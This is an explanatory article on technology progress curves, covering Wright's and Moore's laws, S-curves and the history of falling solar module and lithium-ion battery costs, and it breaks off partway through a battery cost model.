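# Historical analogies for technology progress curves: slow starts, rapid improvement and stalls, from solar power and batteries to AI

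## What does a technology progress curve show?

A technology progress curve plots a technology's performance, unit cost or adoption against time or cumulative production (the total quantity ever made). Economists and engineers have drawn such curves since the 1930s, first for aeroplanes and later for transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. Some technologies improve for decades in a few specialised uses and then become cheap and common within several years. Others level off, and a few become more expensive. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the US doubled or tripled. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use these histories as analogies, and how useful an analogy is depends partly on what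 the curve measures.

### Performance, cost and adoption

For a single technology, performance, cost and adoption can move at very different speeds. The performance of solar cells is usually measured by efficiency, the share of the energy in sunlight that a cell turns into electricity. The American inventor Charles Fritts built selenium cells in 1883 with an efficiency below 1%. The first practical silicon cell, which Bell Labs demonstrated in April 1954, reached about 6%, according to the American Physical Society's short history *April 25, 1954* (2009). pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists records, as of June 2026, of 28.1% for a large silicon cell and 26.4% for a large module (a finished panel). So the best silicon cell efficiency rose a little less than fivefold in 72 years.

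The price of solar panels has changed far more than their efficiency. Farmer and Lafond put a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, about $1,910 in 2013 money, and at $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330, or 99.96%. pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) reported a benchmark export price for Chinese modules of $0.109 per watt in late July 2026 (TOPCon is a design of silicon cell). Better efficiency accounts for only a small part of the 2,330-fold fall. A panel's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by its watts per square metre, so a fivefold gain in efficiency cuts the cost per watt fivefold if nothing else changes. The remaining factor of more than 400 came from a lower cost per square metre.

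Adoption grew faster still. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives the world's cumulative solar capacity as 0.3 megawatts in 1976 and 578,553 megawatts in 2019, nearly a two-million-fold increase. SolarQuarter (2026) reported that the world added more than 500,000 megawatts in 2025 alone, close to the cumulative total in 2019.

Even "cost" can be measured in different ways. The long-run series behind Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) covers only the panel, without installation or other equipment, and joins three datasets end to end. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of the rest of a solar installation had not fallen as fast as the cost of the panel. Most such series also record prices, because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. A price includes a profit margin, which can grow or disappear without any change at the factory.

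### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. His explanation for the falling cost of labour, as summarised in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), was that workers gain experience with the process and the materials and get better tools. The regularity that now carries his name is that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

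C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C is unit cost, C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b is a constant that differs between technologies. Each time x doubles, cost falls to 2^(−b) times its previous value. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances represent equal ratios.

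*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.38 for solar modules, which makes the learning rate 23%. Our World in Data uses 20%, close to the average over many earlier studies. A footnote there derives 19.3% from the 1976 and 2019 figures, but this looks like an arithmetic error. Capacity doubled 20.9 times while the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt, so each doubling divided the price by about 1.31, a fall of 24%. A range of 20 to 24% is a fair reading of the evidence.

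The other common formula has time in place of production. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In its general form, Moore's law states that cost or performance improves by a fixed percentage per year. For cost:

C = C₀ · e^(μt)

where t is time in years and μ is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues' estimate of μ for solar modules is −0.121, a fall of about 11% a year.

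In most data, it is nearly impossible to tell whether costs follow Wright's law, which relates them to cumulative production, or Moore's law, which relates them to time. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀ · e^(rt), Wright's law becomes C = C₀ · e^(−brt), which is Moore's law with μ = −br. Lafond and colleagues trace this observation to a 1979 paper by Sahal. Their solar figures fit it closely, with b = 0.38 and r = 0.318 a year giving br = 0.121. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also treats the two laws as compatible under exponential growth.

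A technology with a high learning rate becomes cheap quickly only if its production also doubles often. The figures below follow from the estimates of Lafond and colleagues.

| Technology | Learning rate | Years for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 47% | 1.1 | 45% |
| Geothermal electricity | 47% | 13 | 5% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
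| Polypropylene (a plastic) | 17% | 1.7 | 10% |

Hard disks and geothermal power have the same learning rate, but the cost of hard disks fell about nine times as fast per year.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. Suppose solar factories had stopped expanding and repeated the last year's output every year. At the growth rate above, cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, but with constant output the next three doublings would take about 3.7, 7.3 and 14.7 years. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost would shrink towards zero even with the same learning rate, while under Moore's law it would continue at 11%. Historical data seldom provide a clean test of this difference, because booms and slumps in yearly output partly average out in cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that cumulative production must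 be smoother than yearly output.

A good fit to Wright's law also doesn't prove that production causes the fall in cost, since lower prices attract buyers, which raises production. According to Our World in Data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate these two effects by studying weapons production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war rather than the price. Prices fell as output surged, then fell more slowly once demand shrank after the war. This is good evidence that making more of something can lower its cost, but there may be other causes too. Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Magee and others that measured experience by yearly patents and found fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially.

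### The S-curve

Neither law contains an end point. Adoption plainly has one, since a market runs out of buyers, and so do many measures of performance. The usual model for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of L. The amount added per year is k·y·(1 − y/L). While y is tiny, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At 5% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 95% of its starting value, so a plot of the early years gives very little sign of a ceiling. The yearly addition is largest at t₀, the inflection point, and shrinks from then on. Half the growth has already happened by then, so this point comes much later than the takeoff that people often call an "inflection point" in everyday speech.

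A performance ceiling usually applies to one design rather than to a whole technology. Work cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* puts the efficiency limit for silicon cells at 29.4%, only 1.3 percentage points above the 28.1% record. But cells that stack a layer of perovskite, a different light-absorbing material, on top of silicon have reached 35.2% at a size of one square centimetre and 34.3% at 261 square centimetres, according to pv magazine's list of records. An S-curve fitted only to silicon cells could therefore underestimate how efficient solar cells can become, even if it is right about silicon.

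### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a new product costs 100 times as much as the one it would replace, and its cost falls by 20% every year while the old product's price stays the same. The two will cost the same after n years, where 0.8ⁿ = 1/100, so n is about 20.6.

| Year | Cost relative to the old product | Output per dollar relative to the old product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
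| 5 | 33 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

After ten years of excellent progress, the product still costs more than ten times as much as its competitor, and almost nobody outside the field has a reason to care. Five years after their prices meet, it costs well under half as much. Sales would probably stay close to zero for two decades and then rise sharply, even though progress in the laboratory and the factory had not sped up.

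The choice of axes changes how the same progress looks. On a linear plot of cost, the line falls steeply at first and then runs almost flat along the bottom of the chart. Nearly 90% of the total drop is over by year ten, and the crossing at year 21 is invisible because cost moves only from 1.15 to 0.92 on a scale that runs to 100. Someone glancing at that chart in year 15 might conclude that progress had stopped. A linear plot of output per dollar, made from the same numbers, looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, so a reader would naturally conclude that a breakthrough came around year 20. On a logarithmic axis both are straight lines, which accurately shows that the rate of improvement never changed.

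This is threshold crossing, in which steady improvement makes a technology good or cheap enough for a much larger use. The alternative is that improvement itself speeds up. If the yearly fall in the example jumped from 20% to 40% after year ten, parity would come before year 15. In both cases, a newspaper reader would see a little-known product become ubiquitous within a few years, but only the second would show a kink on the logarithmic cost plot. Anyone with the cost series in year ten could have roughly predicted when the threshold would be crossed, but the jump to 40% would have made that forecast badly wrong.

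As a technology gets cheaper, it crosses several thresholds, each opening a larger market. Solar cells powered the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, when no household could have afforded them, and later moved into calculators and onto roofs. Crossing a threshold can also make costs fall faster. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. New buyers make those doublings more frequent, so cost falls faster per year even though the learning rate hasn't changed. With cost and production on logarithmic scales, the curve bends when plotted against time but stays straight when plotted against cumulative production. Whether progress "accelerated" in that case depends on the horizontal axis, so anyone claiming acceleration should say which axis they are using.

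### Stalls and interruptions

A stall is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement, but a temporary interruption looks the same while it is happening. The price of Chinese solar modules for export rose more than 30% in about five weeks, to $0.115 per watt on January 20, 2026, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). The report linked the rise to the removal of China's export tax rebates and to more expensive cells. Removing a rebate raises the price for foreign buyers without changing the manufacturing process, so that part of the rise is weak evidence of a technological stall. By late July the price had fallen to $0.109.

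It is harder to tell whether the cost of solar electricity has stalled. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the average cost of power from new large solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024, and described renewable costs as stabilising after more than a decade of steep declines. One flat year is not enough to show a stall. In the module data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.121 a year, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.153. If those changes follow a normal distribution, about one year in five should bring no fall even with the trend intact. Three years with no net fall would happen about one time in twelve, and ten such years less than one time in a hundred. These odds are only a rough guide to IRENA's figure, because they apply to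 panels and the cost of electricity also includes construction and finance. Still, they suggest waiting several years before calling a pause in a noisy series a stall.

Performance, cost and adoption can also stall separately. Silicon cells have little room left to become more efficient, and the cost of solar electricity was flat in 2025, yet installations that year were enormous. Adoption can keep rising long after performance levels off, because the product is already good enough and many potential buyers do not have it yet. In the 1950s, by contrast, adoption lagged behind performance. Bell Labs had raised the efficiency of silicon cells from about 1% to 6% in little more than a decade, but the first attempts to sell them attracted few customers because the cells cost too much for almost any use on the ground.

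## Why did solar power take half a century to become cheap?

Satellite builders were the first buyers who could afford silicon cells. Electricity in orbit cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, which *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012) puts at a thousand or more times the US wholesale price. Solar power on the ground therefore had to become roughly a thousand times cheaper to compete with ordinary power stations. Module prices fell by about 11% a year on average. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes 57 years, which would be 2015 if counted from the launch of Vanguard I in 1958. Martin Green, a solar cell researcher at the University of New South Wales, recalled in *How have solar cells undercut coal?* (Demming, 2019) that bids to supply solar electricity began to undercut conventional power by wide margins in 2016. The calculation is rough, since the price of power in orbit covers more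 than panels, but it suggests that steady exponential improvement from such a high starting price would take about half a century.

Prices fell unevenly, though. Figures in Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* (2024) imply that module prices fell about 20% a year from 1974 to 1981, 7 or 8% a year over the next two decades, and about 15% a year in the two decades after that. These shifts follow changes in who was paying for solar power.

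### Satellites, public research and calculators

Bell Labs came to the silicon cell partly by accident. In 1940 its researcher Russell Ohl noticed that a cracked piece of silicon produced a current in the light, according to Martinborough Star's *The father of PV solar*. Gregory Nemet, who studies energy innovation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained in Hear This Idea's *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap* that the company also wanted power for remote telephone equipment, and that its staff knew silicon from their work on transistors. In the 1960s and 1970s the US space programme and Department of Defense made up more than half of the world market. They wanted reliable, light cells and cared much less about price. Nemet considers the 15 years from 1958 to the 1973 oil crisis wasted.

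After the oil crisis, the US invested more than a billion dollars in solar research in about ten years. The government also bought panels through a programme called the Block Buy, which set tougher price and efficiency targets over time. Paul Maycock, an official formerly of the chip maker Texas Instruments, drew an experience curve for solar modules in 1975 and extended it down to the cost of fossil power. Module costs fell fivefold between 1974 and 1981. Nemet credits universities and government laboratories with ten of the 16 advances in the efficiency record for laboratory cells after 1980. These institutions had no large-scale production to learn from, so manufacturing experience can't explain their results.

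Ronald Reagan's administration cut the solar budget by 90% in the three years after 1981, and the Block Buy ended in 1985. In Europe, Wolfgang Palz, who led the European Commission's solar research, asked in 1983 for at least 900 million European Currency Units (the forerunner of the euro) to build factories and subsidise buyers, but the Commission kept spending a few tens of millions a year.

Until the late 1990s the industry grew mainly through niche markets, small groups of buyers for whom solar power was worth a high price. Telephone relay stations and houses far from the grid had few good alternatives, and pocket calculators needed so little power that the price per watt hardly mattered. None of these markets depended on subsidy. Nemet thinks solar was lucky to have them, because many technologies have no similar early markets. Worldwide capacity grew more than a hundredfold between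 1981 and 2001, and module prices fell by 79%.

### Subsidies in Japan and Germany, factories in China

In the mid-1990s Japan began to subsidize rooftop solar systems. The subsidy shrank each year and reached zero after ten years. By 2000 Japan was installing more than 15,000 systems a year. A large factory takes years to earn back its cost, so investors need to believe that demand will last. Nemet argues that a subsidy with a long, clear timetable reassures them more than a generous one that could vanish suddenly, like California's incentives of the early 1980s.

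Germany went further in the 2000s with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity that an owner supplies to the grid. Science|Business credits the resulting boom with 30-fold growth in the world market. Demand became large enough for toolmakers to design machines for solar factories. A silicon shortage in the middle of the decade pushed module prices up for a while, but factories kept getting bigger.

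Most of the new ones were in China. China's share of world cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, according to the American think tank ITIF (2020), which attributes the rise partly to subsidies. Chinese entrepreneurs, many of whose engineers had trained in Australia, hired and expanded faster than their German rivals. China introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011. At about that time, Germany was winding down its subsidies, and some of its leading manufacturers went bankrupt.

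Module prices fell faster between 2001 and 2021 than in the previous two decades because capacity doubled more often and prices fell further with each doubling. In the earlier period, world capacity grew a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and prices fell by 79%. That is a learning rate (the price fall per doubling) of about 21%. Between 2001 and 2021, capacity grew more than 600-fold, or about 9.2 doublings, and prices fell by 96%, a learning rate of about 29%. Part of the increase in the learning rate may reflect lost profit rather than better manufacturing, since overcapacity drove many companies out of the industry between 2011 and 2013.

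### Prices and installations in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 differ by almost a third. pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026) reports the lowest, 511 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), from the International Renewable Energy Agency. PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* reports the highest, 664 GW, from the industry association SolarPower Europe. Part of the gap probably arises because some statisticians count the direct current that panels produce, while others count the smaller alternating-current output of the finished plant. The International Energy Agency (IEA) first counted 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and put solar's share of the world's electricity at just over 8%.

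Forecasters expect a clear drop in new solar installations in 2026. The IEA now counts 634 GW for 2025 and forecasts 547 GW for 2026, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF expects a fall from 655 to 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). China's expected fall, from 383 to 243 GW, is larger than that global decline. In June 2025 its government replaced guaranteed payments for new solar plants with competitive auctions, and the midday price of electricity has collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power. Cheap storage would let owners sell that power in the evening instead.

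Panels remain very cheap outside the US. Joule Post gives an average price of €0.114 per watt in Europe in September 2026 and a median of $0.385 in the US in October, about three times as much. The US government set a minimum import price of $0.38 per watt from December 4, 2026, with a 15% tariff on top, so American prices are now a poor guide to what a panel costs to make. The rest of the plant has become cheaper too. The whole cost of building large plants has fallen 88% since 2010, according to IRENA figures in Kizhakedath (2026), *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*.

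If Wright's law holds, slower growth in solar capacity will slow the fall in prices. SolarPower Europe counted a little over 3,000 GW of solar capacity worldwide at the start of 2026. The IEA expects another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). At that rate, the next doubling would take about five years instead of 2.2, so with an unchanged learning rate, module prices would fall by about 5% a year rather than 11%.

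### What made a panel cheaper

A learning rate describes the fall in cost without explaining it. To find the causes, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an equation for the manufacturing cost of a silicon module per watt and filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012:

C = α/(σ·A·η·y) · [A·v·ρ·pₛ + c·A + p₀·(K/K₀)^(−b)]

The expression in square brackets is the cost of making one cell. The first term is the cost of silicon, calculated from the area A of the wafer (the thin slice of silicon made into a cell), the volume v of silicon used per unit of area including waste, silicon's density ρ, and its price pₛ. The second term is the cost of other materials, such as glass, metal paste and the frame, at c per unit of area. The third covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which cost less per cell in a larger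 plant. K is the plant's yearly output, and p₀ is the cost at a reference output K₀. With b = 0.27, a tenfold increase in plant output cuts the third term by 46%.

The factor in front converts cost per cell into cost per watt. It contains the strength of sunlight σ, the module's efficiency η, the yield y (the share of production that isn't faulty), and the share α of the module's surface that cells cover.

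| Cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Costs that depend on plant size | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

The cost of silicon per watt of solar modules fell 78-fold between 1980 and 2012 because several smaller gains multiplied. In 1980, each square centimetre of wafer used up 0.58 grams of silicon, most of it lost in sawing and other steps, at $126 a kilogram. By 2012 it used 0.09 grams at $26 a kilogram, which made the silicon for each square centimetre about 30 times cheaper. Module efficiency also rose from 8 to 15.2% and yield from 75 to 95%, so each watt needed less wafer.

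Multiplication makes it hard to credit each cause with a number of dollars. An efficiency gain saves a lot of money while silicon is expensive and little once it's cheap, so the answer depends on which change comes first. Kavlak and colleagues got round this by using a typical value of each cost component over the period, the logarithmic mean:

(C₁ − C₂) / ln(C₁/C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the component's cost at the start and the end. For 1980 to 2001, the means are $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant-size costs, which add up to about $12.3. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% and divides all three components, so its contribution is $12.3 × ln(13/8), or about $6 per watt. This is 24% of the total fall of $24.99.

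Plant size affects only the third component, which had a logarithmic mean of about $1.08 between 2001 and 2012. Over that period, the number of modules a typical plant made each year rose 41-fold. Multiplying the mean by 0.27 × ln(41), which is very close to 1, shows that larger plants saved about $1.08 per watt, or 36% of the total fall of $3.00.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
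|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

Over the whole period, Kavlak and colleagues credit efficiency with 23% of the fall in cost and plant size with 11%. These shares are measured in dollars, and 89% of the dollar fall came before 2001. Weighting the periods before and after 2001 by the logarithm of the fall instead, so that equal percentage falls count equally, gives efficiency and plant size about 19% each. The second weighting is arguably better for explaining when solar power became competitive, because panels were still too expensive for the grid after the first $25 of the fall, and the last $3 brought them close to competing with other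 sources.

The shares also depend on how the modeller writes the equation. In 2006, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues later attributed 8% to them. Nemet had treated all costs as dependent on plant size and left out materials other than silicon. The two estimates differ nearly sixfold, so the broad shift from efficiency to scale is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

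### Research, learning by doing and scale

Kavlak and colleagues attributed each engineering change, such as higher efficiency or larger wafers, to a broader process. They credited research and development with the changes in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use, and with half of the savings on other materials. They credited economies of scale, the savings from larger factories and bulk purchases, with the effects of plant size, the other half of the materials savings and the change in silicon price after 2001. They credited learning by doing, which they defined narrowly as small improvements from repeating routine production, only with the change in yield. By this division, research accounts for 59% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Most of the rest came from silicon becoming cheaper before 2001 because of the chip industry. For the period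 after 2001, research accounts for about 43% and scale for about 47%.

The 7% figure for learning by doing is surprising, because Wright explained cheaper aeroplanes by workers gaining experience. The figure depends heavily on how learning by doing is defined. If practice on the factory floor, rather than research, had produced all the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use, learning by doing would account for 33%. Kavlak and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to both of these changes. Still, the solar experience curve clearly has several causes, and doubling production doesn't necessarily bring about all of them. A government that bought panels but closed its laboratories might not get the usual learning rate.

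Policies that created a market for solar power, such as feed-in tariffs, account for an estimated 60% of the fall in cost, according to the same study. This figure adds the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of research, assuming that companies did half of the research and did it because policy had created customers. If private research had achieved nothing, an unlikely case according to the study, the share would be roughly a third. *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, from MIT News, attributes about another 30% to publicly funded research.

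The 60% figure is probably too high for the years before 2001. It includes all the growth of factories as an effect of policy, although for much of that time manufacturers were selling to telephone companies and calculator makers without any subsidy. The case for policy is much stronger in the 2000s, when Germany was paying for a large share of the world's panels. Nemet told MIT News that growth in demand had been the most important driver of the fall in costs over the previous 15 years, and he attributed that growth to policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China.

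### Inventions from other industries

Solar manufacturers used inventions from other industries. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations since 1970 that changed at least one variable in a cost equation for a complete solar installation. The team searched papers, patents and company documents, and asked industry experts to check the list. About half of the innovations affected the module and half the rest of the installation. Many came from the semiconductor and electronics industries, and others from metallurgy, glass and oil drilling. pv magazine reported that most of the 81 came from outside the solar sector, but the paper draws no main conclusions from such counts, because one innovation can be far more important than another and the list isn't complete.

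In the 1980s, manufacturers began to replace the saws that cut silicon blocks into wafers with wire saws, a technology Nemet traces to the makers of radial tyres. Kavlak and colleagues added the new saw to their equation for the cost of a 1980 module. In their calculation, it reduced silicon use by 44% and raised a plant's output by 30%, lowering the module's cost from $29 to $24 per watt. Nearly all of the saving came from using less silicon.

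That estimate is for mature wire saws. Early ones cut thin wafers slowly, their wafers broke more easily in later steps, and until the mid-1990s their wire and slurry cost more than the supplies for the old saws. Other borrowed techniques also had to be adapted. Screen printing of metal contacts came from electronic circuits, but most of the silver pastes used there didn't suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones. A technology can benefit greatly from other industries' techniques and still need its own researchers and customers to make them worth using.

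Solar manufacturers could therefore use decades of work that the chip industry had already paid for. In the 2018 cost model, at most 23% of the fall in module cost came from outside the solar industry. That limit leaves out some of the borrowed work, because the model counts all gains in efficiency and silicon use, including those from the wire saw, as coming from the solar industry.

### How much depended on chance?

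Martin Green rejected the 2018 analysis's whole approach as incomplete, arguing in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that it overlooks chance meetings of people and events "without which photovoltaics likely would still be expensive". His main example, as told in pv magazine's *The butterfly effect of Chinese PV listings* (2019), begins with Shi Zhengrong, who took a doctorate at Green's university. Shi founded the company Suntech, which opened its first production line in China in 2002 with the university's backing and grew quickly by selling panels to Germany. This growth attracted American investment banks, and Suntech listed its shares in New York in 2005. Investors then looked for similar companies, and by the time the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, nine Chinese solar manufacturers had listed in the US. They used the money they raised to build more factories than the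 market needed, and prices dropped.

Green is right that the cost model leaves this out. The model takes plant size as given. A typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of yearly output between 2001 and 2012, and the model calculates how much money that growth saved. It can't explain why anyone built such large plants, or why they did so in those years. Green's history could therefore be entirely true without changing any of the percentages in the table.

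His stronger claim, that solar power would probably still be expensive, has less support. Germany was offering a guaranteed price for solar electricity, whoever had made the panels, so any manufacturer who could cut costs stood to gain a lot. China also had plenty of experience in mass production. Someone else would probably have built large factories if Shi hadn't. Chance could easily have changed the date by several years, but it is much less likely to have determined whether solar power became cheap at all. If the first listing had come three years later, it would have run into the financial crisis, and the other companies might have waited years for the money.

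An older case suggests, on thin evidence, that much could depend on one person. The Canadian inventor George Cove demonstrated a solar panel on New York rooftops in the early 1900s and founded a company with $5 million of capital to sell it, according to *How the kidnapping of a solar energy pioneer impacted the cost* (2023). Newspapers as far away as Australia published articles imagining a world running on such machines. But Cove lacked a semiconductor industry to borrow from and the decades of later physics that Bell Labs drew on. An early commercial start would have helped only if his device could have improved as much as silicon did.

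Nemet gives people and events as much space as Green does. According to e-mc2.gr's *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?*, his book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* is based on 70 interviews in 18 countries. In PBS Wisconsin's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, he described Australians moving to the US, Germans going to China, and Chinese engineers training in Australia and returning home to start companies. In his summary, the US created the technology, Germany built a market and China made it cheap. Nemet thinks other governments could repeat this sequence deliberately and faster, whereas Green sees luck in it.

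Nemet estimates that solar power lost about 35 years: 15 from 1958 to 1973, another 15 after the American cuts of 1981, and about five after the financial crisis. He thinks a determined effort could have recovered about half of them. Prices fell by about 20% a year in the 1970s while the US government was paying for both research and panels, which supports his view. He says engineers had essentially worked out the modern panel by about 1985, and that the remaining work was mostly scaling up. But some later improvements still needed time. Wire saws took until the mid-1990s to mature, and Green told Demming that he first drew his more efficient PERC cell (passivated emitter and rear cell) in 1983, made a good one in 1988, and saw it become the industry's main product only around 2019. More money in the 1980s would probably have shortened those delays without removing them, which fits Nemet's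 estimate that only about half the lost years were recoverable.

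## How did batteries improve, and what had the lack of cheap storage held back?

Solar panels produce nothing at night, however cheap they become, so solar power needs a complementary technology to be useful after dark. For power grids, that now mostly means lithium-ion batteries. These developed much as solar cells did, starting in research laboratories and then selling to small groups of buyers who would pay a high price. Poor batteries had also held back electric cars, long before anyone worried about storing solar power.

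### From the laboratory to phones, cars and power grids

A lithium-ion battery has two electrodes that can both hold lithium. Charging moves lithium ions through a liquid from one electrode, the cathode, to the other, the anode. The ions return when the battery supplies power. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, built an early rechargeable version in the 1970s with a titanium disulfide cathode. It delivered a little over 2 volts. Its metallic lithium anode grew needles after repeated charging, which could short-circuit the cell and start a fire. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford showed that a lithium cobalt oxide cathode could deliver about 4 volts. Five years later Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, replaced the metallic lithium with a form of carbon, which made the battery much safer. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991, at first for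 camcorders.

Buyers of camcorders, phones and laptops would pay a lot for a light battery. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, give an average cell price of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for 1995 to 2000. At that price, the cells for a 4-watt-hour phone battery cost about $9, while those for a 60 kWh car battery would have cost about $128,000. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 cells of the type used in laptops. Lithium-ion batteries came to power grids later still. In 2017 Tesla built a 129-megawatt-hour battery in South Australia, then the largest lithium-ion battery in the world.

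The price of a complete battery pack, as tracked by BloombergNEF, fell from $1,100 per kWh in 2010 to $156 in 2019, according to Slashdot's *Will Plunging Battery Prices Start a Boom In Electric Power?*. The 2026 average was $117, despite price rises in 2022 and 2026, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. In about 2016, BloombergNEF expected packs to cost $120 per kWh in 2030, but they were already cheaper than that in 2025.

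### How fast did the price fall?

Estimates of the learning rate for lithium-ion cells used to range from 14 to 30%. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) extended the price series behind the earlier studies and found that the projected date for cells to reach $75 per kWh ranged from 2009 to 2027. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of years. Some analysts had also ignored inflation, or compared the price of cylindrical cells with the production of cells of every shape.

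Ziegler and Trancik traced 25 price series back to their original sources where they could, and combined the most reliable into two, one for cylindrical cells and one for cells of all shapes. The inflation-adjusted price of cells fell by about 97% after 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. These learning rates are almost the same as the 20 to 24% for solar modules.

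The price also fell by 40% with each doubling of patent filings, but this doesn't show that research had twice the effect of production. Patents and production both rose over time, so the price correlates closely with all three. This also makes it hard to choose between Wright's law and Moore's law.

Price per kWh leaves out another improvement. The best cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018. A phone maker would gladly pay for this, because a smaller battery leaves room for other parts. Ziegler and Trancik therefore counted energy density, the energy stored per litre, as part of what the buyer gets:

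price per unit of service = (price per kWh) / (energy density)

Energy density grew by about 4.7% a year. If the price per kWh falls 13% a year, the price per unit of service, which also counts the gain in energy density, falls 17% (0.869/1.047 = 0.83). The same adjustment raises the learning rate from 20% to 27% for all cells, and from 24% to 31% for cylindrical ones.

This formula gives a doubling of energy density the same weight as a halving of price. Ziegler and Trancik had no survey of buyers to support that weighting and call it a first attempt. It seems reasonable for phones and cars, but the owner of a grid battery in a field has little reason to pay for compactness, so the 20% figure is the better one for storing solar power.

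Ziegler and Trancik also suggested that batteries could get cheaper faster once designers stopped trying to make them small. Later prices fit this idea. BloombergNEF figures cited by Kothari imply that packs for stationary storage cost about $72 per kWh in 2025, and packs for electric vehicles about $102. Many stationary batteries use lithium iron phosphate, which stores less energy per litre but needs no cobalt or nickel. Chinese overcapacity also pushed prices down, so compactness doesn't explain the whole gap.

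### Why did cells become cheaper?

Jessika Trancik of MIT worked on both the solar cost model of 2018 and the battery model of 2021, and the two use the same method. Ziegler and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a cylindrical cell 18 millimetres wide and 65 long, the standard laptop size. They filled it in for the late 1990s and the early 2010s with data from about 280 references. In simplified form:

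cost per kWh = (materials + casing + factory costs, per cell) / (Q · u · V · y)

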